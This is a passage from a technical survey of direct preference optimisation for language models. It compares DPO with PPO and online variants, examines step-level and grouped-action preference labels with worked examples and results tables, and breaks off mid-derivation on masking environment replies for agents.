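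This argument rests on arithmetic, and the experiments on coverage do not test it, since Song and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also question part of the usual case for online training, that learners see their own mistakes and learn to recover from them. A language model can only append tokens, so they doubt that this applies unless the model can somehow backtrack. A model that can write "that step was wrong" and try again can do so, and this part of the case is therefore probably stronger for long reasoning than for summaries.

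### Adding only the missing penalty

Song and colleagues also tested how much the missing penalty matters. Their method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss and fixed pairs, but also samples answers from the model being trained and penalises divergence from the reference model on those samples. It doesn't need labels for the samples or a separate reward model.

On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% for Pythia 2.8B. Divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one PPO achieved in earlier work, so the penalty seems to explain only part of the difference.

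They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.0 for the original model, 28.4 for DPO and 30.7 for HyPO.

Developers sometimes want training to move probability to answers outside the data. In the earlier example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifted probability to "Yes". Song and colleagues give a similar example in which the third answer is the best one, so the model has extrapolated correctly.

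### When the model cannot express the right rewards

Even with perfect coverage and unlimited labels, DPO can make a model worse. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the case where the true reward is not among the implicit rewards the model can express, which statisticians call misspecification. DPO then fits the closest implicit reward the model can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

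Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and it writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta=0$, so all three are equally likely. Relative to C, training can make B more likely and A less likely, or the reverse, but it cannot make both more likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula prefer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The model's implicit reward difference between B and C is $\beta\theta$, so DPO fits these labels perfectly by setting $\theta=1/\beta$. This correctly favours B over C but also lowers the probability of A, the best answer. The table shows the results with $\beta=1$.

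| Training | A (reward 3) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B against C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, each pair equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Best $\theta$ for the two-stage objective | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

The calculation uses exact preference frequencies and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor a failure of the optimiser causes the bad result in the second row. This result is worse than likelihood displacement, because a worse answer gains probability while a better one loses it, and the average reward drops below its starting value.

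The outcome depends on which pairs the developer collected. DPO moves the model in the wrong direction once comparisons of B with C make up more than about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common. Gopalan and colleagues describe a milder example from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), in which symmetric rewards leave the model exactly where it started.

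The two-stage method looks for the $\theta$ that gives the highest average reward, minus the penalty, over the model's own answers. If the reward model is accurate, this avoids the problem, because how often a pair appeared in the preference data no longer matters.

Song and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for DPO, assuming the implicit reward is accurate on the data. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage is not enough, but the two results are compatible because no value of $\theta$ makes the implicit reward accurate in their setting.

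### A repair with extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the data. It trains the offsets along with the model and discards them afterwards. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves, and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore limits them to changes in reward that would not affect the two-stage solution, assuming the model stays close to its starting point.

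In the example, A and B must therefore share an offset, while C can have its own. Adding offsets of 2.5 for A and B and 1 for C to implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. All the comparisons then fit exactly, so their relative frequencies no longer matter. With $\beta=1$, the model writes A 51% of the time and has an average reward of 2.20. This moves the model in the right direction but not all the way to the optimum, because the repair is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model near its starting point.

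The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In tests with several models, AuxDPO's advantage was also large when they trained only a small part of each model, as you would expect if limited capacity is the cause.

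It is less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason given. The restriction requires the answers' gradients, weighted by the offsets, to sum to zero. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has answers, so those gradients could all be linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero would satisfy the restriction, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. For large models, the researchers enforce the restriction only approximately, one batch at a time, and stop the offsets from shrinking to zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a kind of regularisation that the theory does not describe.

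### DPO against PPO on single answers

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the latest model, has a reward model or a program label them, trains on the resulting pairs, and repeats. In this table, "before" refers to the model with supervised fine-tuning only.

| Task and model | Measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
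|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

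DPO reached its good safety result only after changes to the starting model and the training data. When it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of answers were safe after DPO. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference data raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step made the model much less helpful.

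PPO also depended on its setup. With a batch size of 64 and a basic setup, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. It reached 44.4% after the researchers rescaled its training signal, used larger batches and gradually updated the reference model towards the model being trained. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the improved PPO solved slightly fewer of these problems than fine-tuning alone (29.4% against 30.0%). The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other alignment methods in all cases therefore holds against DPO, but not against plain fine-tuning.

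DPO's worst results are in programming, although they probably make it look more limited than it is. In the competition task, the correct and incorrect programs all came from the dataset, so they may have looked very different from the model's own code. After one pass through the data, the model wrote what Xu and colleagues call "meaningless code snippets". They used DPO without an extra term to keep the correct programs probable. Pang and colleagues' large gains came from adding such a term and training on the model's own solutions, though their task, school mathematics, is easier.

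Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported a much smaller advantage for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2, on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks, averaging the results across the benchmark categories.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
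| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO had a higher overall score than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Coding was the only category in which it scored higher on every dataset, with an average gain of 2.9 points. It also gained an average of 2.3 points on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but the safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers, and the reasoning gain came mostly from Nectar. PPO scored an average of 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

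The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Better reward models could increase PPO's lead in mathematics. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points.

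### Fresh data or a different loss?

PPO differs from DPO in using fresh samples, a separate reward model and a different update rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Iterative DPO helps to separate these effects because it uses fresh samples and a separate reward model but keeps DPO's loss.

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On safety, it closed the whole gap in safe answers but none of the gap in helpfulness. The remaining gap is not due only to the loss, because PPO draws new samples throughout training, whereas iterative DPO trains on each batch of pairs while the model moves away from the version that generated them.

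Swamy and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, using DPO's loss for both offline and online training. They trained Pythia models on human preferences between summaries. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries per post, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions used the same starting model, number of updates and other settings. GPT-4o judged the online model's summaries better, and the result held over three runs. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

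This is surprising, because the reward model's only information about the preferences comes from the same data. Training a reward model on those data can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training give the same result if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the language model and both stages reach their exact optimum.

Online training's initial advantage may not come from fresh samples as such, because it disappears when the fixed data already resemble the model's own output. The original pairs came from a mix of other models, so the researchers repeated the test with pairs sampled from the fine-tuned starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then did about as well as one round of online training from the same starting point. But adding a round of online training after offline DPO still helped, possibly because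 the model had by then moved away from the fixed data.

Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate. A stronger penalty for leaving the reference model cannot explain the gap between the two versions, since both used the same regulariser. However, results with HyPO suggest that the lack of such a penalty in ordinary DPO may explain part of PPO's lead over it.

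### Why a separate reward model may generalise better

Swamy and colleagues think the main advantage of online reinforcement learning comes from the reward model. They compared three scorers trained on the same preferences from the same starting model: an explicit reward model with a single extra layer, one that used the sum of the language model's log-probabilities, and one that used DPO's log-ratios. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward was the least. The order was the same when the scorers picked the best of many new summaries. This agrees with Razin, Lin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards often generalise worse.

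Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a path requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network can learn the simpler rule for judging from fewer examples, and online training then only has to find a model that does well under that rule. DPO has to directly learn the more complicated task of writing answers. In support, the researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as one of the same size.

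*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* takes a similar view and adds that DPO needs a larger model to fit its objective. It attributes this to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare, and proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities.

Razin, Lin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models generalise worse because they rely on superficial cues, not because writing correct answers is difficult. A network can give correct answers a higher log-ratio than wrong ones without being likely to write either, so an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. For example, Yuan and colleagues' scorer chose good solutions but became worse at writing them. Both sides agree that explicit reward models tend to generalise better from the same data, so a developer has a reason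 to train one whichever explanation is right.

### Where DPO sits in current training

Some developers now use DPO as an intermediate stage, followed by online reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI, which ran the Tülu 2 comparison, trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models in 2025 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers could mostly be checked automatically. For the DPO stage, it took chosen answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family. It presumed that the larger model's answers were better, so people did not have to compare them.

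Neither answer in such a pair comes from the model being trained, so the DPO stage has the full coverage problem. The reinforcement learning stage that follows samples the model's own attempts. When a program checks the final answer, the score also doesn't depend on a reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs. The developers of the smaller SmolLM 3 skipped reinforcement learning, finished training with a close variant of DPO, and then merged several versions of the model.

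## Comparing steps or segments instead of whole answers

DPO can compare parts of answers instead of whole ones. A developer can take an unfinished solution, write two continuations of it, and compare only those. This is ordinary DPO with the unfinished solution added to the prompt. The shared opening cancels out of the loss, so DPO trains the model only on the two continuations.

Under the token-level theory, the preferred step should be the one with the higher total of reward earned during the step plus the value $V^*$ at its end. The value at the starting point cancels because both steps start there.

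Developers have used labels that mean different things. Some mark a step as correct, some record how often attempts succeed after that step, and others come from comparing everything that followed it.

### Labels for correctness

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compare single steps of mathematical solutions. They sampled solutions in numbered steps and kept those with wrong final answers. A person or GPT-4 then looked for the first incorrect step in each, which became the rejected step. To get the chosen step, the researchers sampled new continuations from just before the mistake, kept those that reached the right answer, and took the first step of one of them. They collected about 10,000 pairs this way and used 5,000 to compare Step-DPO with DPO on MATH.

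| Accuracy on MATH (%) | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The advantage over DPO is small for the 7B model and more convincing for the 72B one. Part of the advantage comes from the step pairs showing where the mistake is, which whole-answer labels don't do, rather than from the shorter unit. The DPO baseline also lacked the extra likelihood term that helped so much in Pang and colleagues' experiment.

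The 7B model did better when it had written the chosen steps itself (55.8%) than when GPT-4 had corrected the mistakes (55.1%).

Later methods try to avoid searching for the first mistake or to use more of the solution. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO generates faulty solutions with errors at steps chosen in advance. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO uses only the first wrong step and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead train a model to score all the steps.

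### A correct step that goes nowhere

A correctness label does not measure whether a step helps solve the problem. Suppose the task is to find $x+y$ given $x-y=4$ and $x^2-y^2=24$. Factorising the second equation as $(x-y)(x+y)=24$ nearly solves the problem. Adding 5 to both sides instead gives $x^2-y^2+5=29$, which is also correct but doesn't help.

The table uses made-up probabilities to compare two kinds of training. One gives a reward of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong step, while the other gives a reward of 1 only for the right final answer. Both result columns show the optimal model for $\beta=0.5$.

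| Next step | Reference model | Success afterwards | Trained on correctness | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorise | 20% | 90% | 26% | 38% |
| Add 5 to both sides | 55% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Claim that $(x-y)^2=24$ | 25% | 0% | 4% | 7% |

The reference model solves this problem 40% of the time, and adding 5 does not change that chance. Training on outcomes therefore gives this useless step no credit, and its probability stays at 55%. Training on correctness gives adding 5 as much credit as factorising. Because adding 5 was already common, it gains most of the probability that the wrong step loses.

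If the model faces the same choice after every useless step, it will write an average of about 2.4 useless steps after training on correctness, compared with 1.2 before. With unlimited length, the extra steps only use more tokens, and both trained models would solve about 76 or 77% of such problems. But if a limit stopped them after two of these choices, the model trained on correctness would succeed 39% of the time and the one trained on outcomes 53%. Step labels assign credit more finely than labels on whole answers, but they can make the model short-sighted because they reward each step for how it looks at the time.

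Step-DPO partly guards against this because its chosen steps come from continuations that reached the right answer. In the example, this filter raises the share of chosen steps that factorise from 27% to 45%. The other 55% are still the useless step, which never appears as a rejected step because it is never wrong.

Papers that use the name Step-DPO don't all give the label this meaning, either. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the name for a baseline that counts a step as correct if it is consistent with a right final answer across at least eight completions sampled from it.

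### Labels from rollouts and tree search

To account for where a step leads, a developer can sample several rollouts from it and count how many succeed. If each rollout either passes or fails, and the reference model writes the rollouts, ranking steps by success rate gives the same order as ranking them by $V^*$. With partial scores, the order can differ. A step that always leads to a score of 0.5 has a higher average than one that leads to a score of 1 in 45% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. But at $\beta=0.5$ the second step has the higher $V^*$, 0.68 compared with 0.50, because the optimal model can learn to produce the successful rollouts more often.

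In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) organise the rollouts as a tree. The search repeatedly extends partial solutions, trying promising steps more often while still exploring others. A finished solution scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The researchers add the model's confidence that the reasoning so far is correct, and pass the results back up the tree. They then pair the steps with the highest and lowest estimated values at each depth.

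These estimates are noisy, so Xie and colleagues soften the labels according to how often the search visited each step. If it visited the chosen step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, they treat the label as 75% certain. The loss is then lowest when the difference between implicit rewards is $\log 3\approx 1.1$, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap.

The researchers repeated the search with each newly trained model. For tasks where the initial model did badly, such as MATH, they also added correct reasoning steps from the dataset. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of step labels from that of fresh samples.

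Using the model's confidence in its own work means that steps are again judged partly on how they look. *LongDPO* (2025) applies tree search to long-form writing, which has no final answer to check, so it takes its values entirely from a reward model. *TPO* (2024) keeps more of the tree by ranking several branches at once, and adjusts each step's reward according to how closely related the compared steps are.

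The values can also be used to make training depend on the size of the difference. *CPL* (2024) argues that methods based on the first mistake explore too few lines of reasoning. It adds an estimate of each step's advantage to the loss, meaning how much better the expected result is with that step than with an average one. *GPO* (2025) proves that step-level DPO has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning if exact advantages under the reference model determine the labels. This form of reinforcement learning imitates the reference model's steps, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage.

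### How noisy a few rollouts are

Exact advantages would require unlimited rollouts. Suppose attempts succeed 55% of the time after one step and 45% of the time after another, and a developer samples $n$ rollouts from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45+0.45\times0.55}{n}}\approx\frac{0.70}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Rollouts per step | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
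|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 points | 38% |
| 20 | 16 points | 26% |
| 50 | 10 points | 16% |
| 200 | 5 points | 2% |

The last column uses a normal approximation, which ignores ties. With five rollouts each, the exact chances are 50% for the right order, 26% for the wrong order and 23% for a tie. Breaking ties at random gives the same 38% chance of the wrong order as the approximation.

A developer can discard pairs with a small estimated gap. Keeping only pairs in which one step has at least three more successes out of five than the other would reduce the share of wrong labels to about 22%, but it would also discard 87% of the pairs.

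Noisy labels are less harmful than they may appear from the table, because training averages over many of them. With 400 rollouts, a developer could compare one pair of steps using 200 rollouts per step, or forty pairs using five per step. With five rollouts per step, each pair's label has on average only 24% of the effect of a correct label, but the forty pairs together still give a signal about 1.6 times as strong, relative to random noise, as the single accurate pair. This assumes that the pairs involve similar choices and that the model generalises across them. Averaging whole-answer labels relies on the same assumptions.

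More rollouts don't correct a systematic error. A clever substitution will get a low score if the model can't finish the solution from there. A mistake may get a high score if the model usually corrects it later or reaches the right answer by chance. These problems may help explain why, in Jia and colleagues' test, a scorer trained on rollout labels was worse at locating mistakes than one trained on whole-answer labels.

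### Comparing everything that follows

A comparison can also begin at one step and include everything after it. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that act in a simulated environment. Its method, IPR, places an agent partway through a successful attempt by GPT-4 and lets it complete the task from there. IPR then runs five rollouts after the agent's next action and five after GPT-4's. If the agent's action does worse by more than a set threshold, and its completed attempt also ends with a lower score, the two continuations are added to the dataset as a pair.

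The rollouts only select the pairs. The loss compares the agent's whole remaining trajectory with GPT-4's, so an agent that makes a mistake at step 3 of 10 gets the same negative coefficient for all its actions from step 3 onwards. The label reflects the final result, so it doesn't have a short horizon, but credit is still coarse after the attempts diverge. The full loss also includes a DPO comparison of complete trajectories and ordinary imitation of the successful ones.

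Xiong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on online shopping (WebShop), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and household tasks described in text (ALFWorld). The scores are average rewards out of 100, and the ALFWorld scores are from unfamiliar tasks.

| Training | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without the comparison from one step onwards | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
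| IPR without the comparison of complete trajectories | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without imitation | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Comparing trajectories from one step onwards contributed more than comparing complete trajectories, but removing imitation hurt performance most. Without imitation, the agent ended far below its starting score on InterCode-SQL, as you might expect if the DPO losses made successful actions less likely. Xiong and colleagues added imitation for a similar reason, since correct actions are much rarer than incorrect ones in these tasks.

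The researchers report the best result from several rounds of training. On WebShop, the score was 63.6 after one round, peaked at 71.3 after four and fell to 68.1 after five. Choosing the best round probably inflates the results somewhat, though they did the same for ETO, their trajectory-level DPO baseline.

Xiong and colleagues checked the step labels against a hand-written rule that scores each page an agent reaches on WebShop. The labels matched the rule's ordering for up to 82% of pairs. But this test used only pairs with an estimated gap of at least 0.35, while the threshold for WebShop training was 0.01, so the labels used in training were probably less than 82% accurate.

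The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a more direct method that finds the steps responsible for a failure by intervening on steps of the failed attempt. It then checks corrections to those steps and pairs each correction with the faulty step.

### Sentences as segments

Answers to general questions often have no obvious steps. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) divide them into sentences, arguing that longer segments assign credit too coarsely and shorter ones are hard to judge accurately. GPT-4o scored every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and these five criteria form the method's second dimension. The method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weighted combination of its sentence's scores, in effect giving each sentence its own $\beta$.

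It then pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the chosen answer with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected answer and compares them. Unlike continuations that share an opening, these sentences can have different starting values that don't cancel, as when a sentence from the middle of one answer is compared with the first sentence of another. A sentence may then do well in the comparison partly because of the text before it.

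| Arena-Hard / length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 / 30.7 | 25.4 / 27.1 |
| DPO | 29.4 / 29.1 | 25.9 / 31.7 |
| Sentence scores for helpfulness only | 29.8 / 31.1 | 26.7 / 31.8 |
| Sentence scores for all five aspects | 30.3 / 31.5 | 27.0 / 32.1 |

On Arena-Hard, the full method leads DPO by about one point, but each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly two points either way. Scoring sentences for helpfulness alone accounts for less than a point of that lead. The improvement is consistent but small, even though GPT-4o gave the method far more information than DPO received. These benchmarks also test general instruction-following, so they provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning.

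### Grouping several actions

For agents, a natural unit to compare may be a few actions that together complete part of a task. For example, taking an apple from a fridge requires walking to the fridge, opening it and picking up the apple. Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), a method from *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), compares such groups of actions.

HPL divides a successful attempt by GPT-4o into groups of actions. At the start of each group, it samples an alternative of the same length from the reference model. It then runs five rollouts from the end of each option to estimate how good it is. The final loss combines this comparison with imitation, a comparison of complete trajectories, and IPR's comparison from one step onwards. HPL's curriculum starts with short groups where the estimated gap between the two options is large, and later adds longer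 groups and closer comparisons.

Grouping actions can make comparisons more reliable without extra rollouts. Suppose each of three good actions raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points over its alternative. Comparing a single action with its alternative using five rollouts gives the wrong ranking 38% of the time. If the gains add up, comparing the three actions as a group widens the gap to 30 points and lowers the error rate to about 16% with the same number of rollouts. However, every action in the group gets the same credit, including any that didn't help.

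Grouping also requires fewer rollouts because there are fewer units to score. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, labelling groups took 194,000 to 221,000 model calls, while labelling steps took about 750,000. Collecting data for DPO on complete trajectories took about 30,000. If calls rose in proportion to rollouts, 200 rollouts per step would require about 30 million calls.

Gao and colleagues tested the methods in the same three environments that Xiong and colleagues used. The table gives averages over three runs with Qwen2.5 7B.

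| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.93 ± 0.71 |
| DPO on complete trajectories | 63.47 ± 0.47 |
| Step-level DPO (IPR) | 63.82 ± 0.69 |
| HPL, three equal groups per attempt | 65.20 ± 0.38 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 66.29 ± 0.54 |
| HPL, new group where the model is uncertain | 66.93 ± 0.43 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.28 ± 0.47 |

Gao and colleagues found that step-level DPO was only 0.35 points better than DPO on complete trajectories, which is less than the variation between runs. Xiong and colleagues found a gap of 3.0 points with Llama 2 7B. Part of the difference may be because Xiong and colleagues collected new data over several rounds, while Gao and colleagues collected data only once.

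HPL beats step-level DPO by 3.46 points on an average of six scores, and about three quarters of that lead comes from the two ALFWorld scores. ALFWorld allows up to 30 turns and the other two environments allow up to 10, so the result fits the idea that grouping steps helps most with longer tasks. But three environments are too few to show that length is the reason.

### How much is due to the groups?

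The ablations suggest that the curriculum produced much of HPL's gain. In a separate set of results, the 7B model scored 67.81 with the curriculum and 65.30 without it. Step-level DPO scored 63.82, so HPL led by 1.48 points without the curriculum, and the curriculum added another 2.51. For the 1.5B model, HPL led by 2.09 points without the curriculum, which added another 1.15. The researchers don't report how much these ablation scores varied between runs, so the split is approximate.

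Gao and colleagues also removed each DPO loss in turn and found that removing the group comparison did the most harm. But the curriculum schedules only the group data, so this also removed the curriculum, and the experiment can't show that the groups themselves matter most.

Where the groups begin and end seems to matter less than having groups at all. With the 7B model, cutting the attempt every three actions scored within one point of using GPT-4o's divisions, and scored higher on familiar ALFWorld tasks (85.7% against 82.6%). With the 1.5B model, however, fixed groups of three scored 2.7 points lower on average than GPT-4o's groups.

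Gao and colleagues support grouping with a proposition about bias and variance. It says that groups of a suitable length $k$ can greatly reduce the variance of the loss while adding a bias of at most $\varepsilon$. The length it prescribes is

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon/(2\beta R_{\max})\big)}{\log\gamma}\right\rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward at any step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=0.1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction inside the upper logarithm is 0.005, and $k$ comes to 528 steps. With $\beta=0.3$, the value used in the experiments, it is 637. The tasks last at most 30 turns, and the proposition requires groups shorter than the trajectory, so at these settings it doesn't apply.

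For groups of three actions, at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.3$, the proof's bound on the bias is about 58, although the loss starts at 0.69. The bound is so loose because it allows a reward of 1 at every step, while in these tasks the only reward comes at the end. If the proof instead assumes that a whole attempt earns at most 1, the prescribed length falls to 110 steps, which is still far too long.

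The proof also leaves out the rollouts, which make short groups workable by estimating later rewards. It counts only the rewards inside each group, which are usually zero here, and treats later rewards as an error. The variance argument treats groups from the same trajectory as independent because they don't overlap, but actions in a later group still depend on what happened earlier. The experiments are therefore better evidence for grouping than the proposition is.

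### Learning values without pairs

Another approach is to learn the value of each step directly, without comparing two continuations. OREO and DQO, two offline methods from 2024, train a value network alongside the language model. They use the same relation that underlies DPO's token rewards: a step's implicit reward should equal its immediate reward plus the change in value. If the two sides differ, the value network or the language model must be wrong, so training can penalise the squared difference. A single scored attempt gives such an equation at every step. Developers can therefore use problems on which every attempt failed, whereas DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

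In the earlier twelve-step example, the network learns that the mistake at step 9 ruined a promising solution by training on other attempts that passed through similar situations, some of which succeeded. Once it estimates a high value after step 8 and a low one after step 9, satisfying the equation requires a strongly negative log-ratio at step 9. How accurately credit is assigned to each step therefore depends on how well the network recognises similar situations.

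OREO trains the value network and the language model together to satisfy these equations. DQO uses the language model's probabilities to express the estimated total reward of each action, and trains this estimate with an offline version of an actor-critic algorithm. Both methods need an extra network, but neither needs rollouts from every step. Both papers report better results than other offline methods on GSM8K and MATH.

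*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* still uses preferences between trajectories, but to train a separate scorer with a multi-turn DPO loss. The scorer's log-ratios serve as rewards for individual actions, and an online algorithm combines these rewards with the final result to train the agent. This method also needs no step labels or additional rollouts, but unlike DPO, it does not train purely offline.

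### Choosing the unit

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the length of the unit being compared. Step-DPO's pairs show where the mistake is, 2D-DPO uses detailed scores from GPT-4o, and HPL combines several losses with a curriculum. A fair test would keep the rollouts, training data and other losses the same, and vary only how many steps each comparison covers. HPL's fixed groups come closest, but Gao and colleagues report main results for only one group size.

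It is also unclear how the best unit length depends on the task. Longer units should help when several actions are only useful together, or when the differences between single steps are too small for a few rollouts to detect. Shorter units should help when one action decides the outcome and the rest are routine. A long task can contain both situations, so a single fixed length may not suit all of it.

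Steps are also harder to label when a reasoning model revises its own work. The model may try an approach that fails, then use the result to find a better one. A method that rejects the first mistake would penalise the failed attempt, even though it led to the solution. Rollouts could give the attempt credit, but only if the model generating them can already recover from the failure. The Step-DPO experiments used solutions in short numbered steps, so they don't show how to label this kind of reasoning.

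## When the environment's replies are unpredictable

An agent's trajectory contains both its own actions and the replies it gets from tools, websites or users. The same action can get different replies on different occasions. For example, an agent can search for a hotel room but can't control whether one is free. Developers can easily leave the replies out of the DPO loss, but it is much harder to correct for the agent's good or bad luck in the replies it gets.

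### Masking outside text

Write $s_h$ for the prompt and everything that has happened before turn $h$, $a_h$ for the model's action and $o_h$ for the reply. The probability of a trajectory is then

$$\prod_h \pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,P(o_h\mid s_h,a_h),$$

where $P$ is the environment's probability of giving that reply. Developers rarely know $P$, but DPO doesn't need it. The trained model and the reference model face the same environment, so $P$ appears in both probabilities and drops out of their ratio. Only the log-ratios of the actions remain.

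In practice, developers mask the environment's replies. The model still reads them as context, but the loss excludes their tokens. Without the mask, the loss would include the model's predictions of what a tool will return. Training would then make the replies in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, although the model never has to write either.

### What chance leaves over

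In a predictable environment, an action's implicit reward at the optimum is the change in value it causes, plus any immediate reward. If the reply is random, the model has to choose its action before it knows which state will follow, so the implicit reward can only reflect the average. If all the reward comes at the end, then for every action but the last

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})\big]-V^*(s_h).$$

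Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, add these equations up over a trajectory $\tau$. (They are not the group behind IPR.) The total reward comes to

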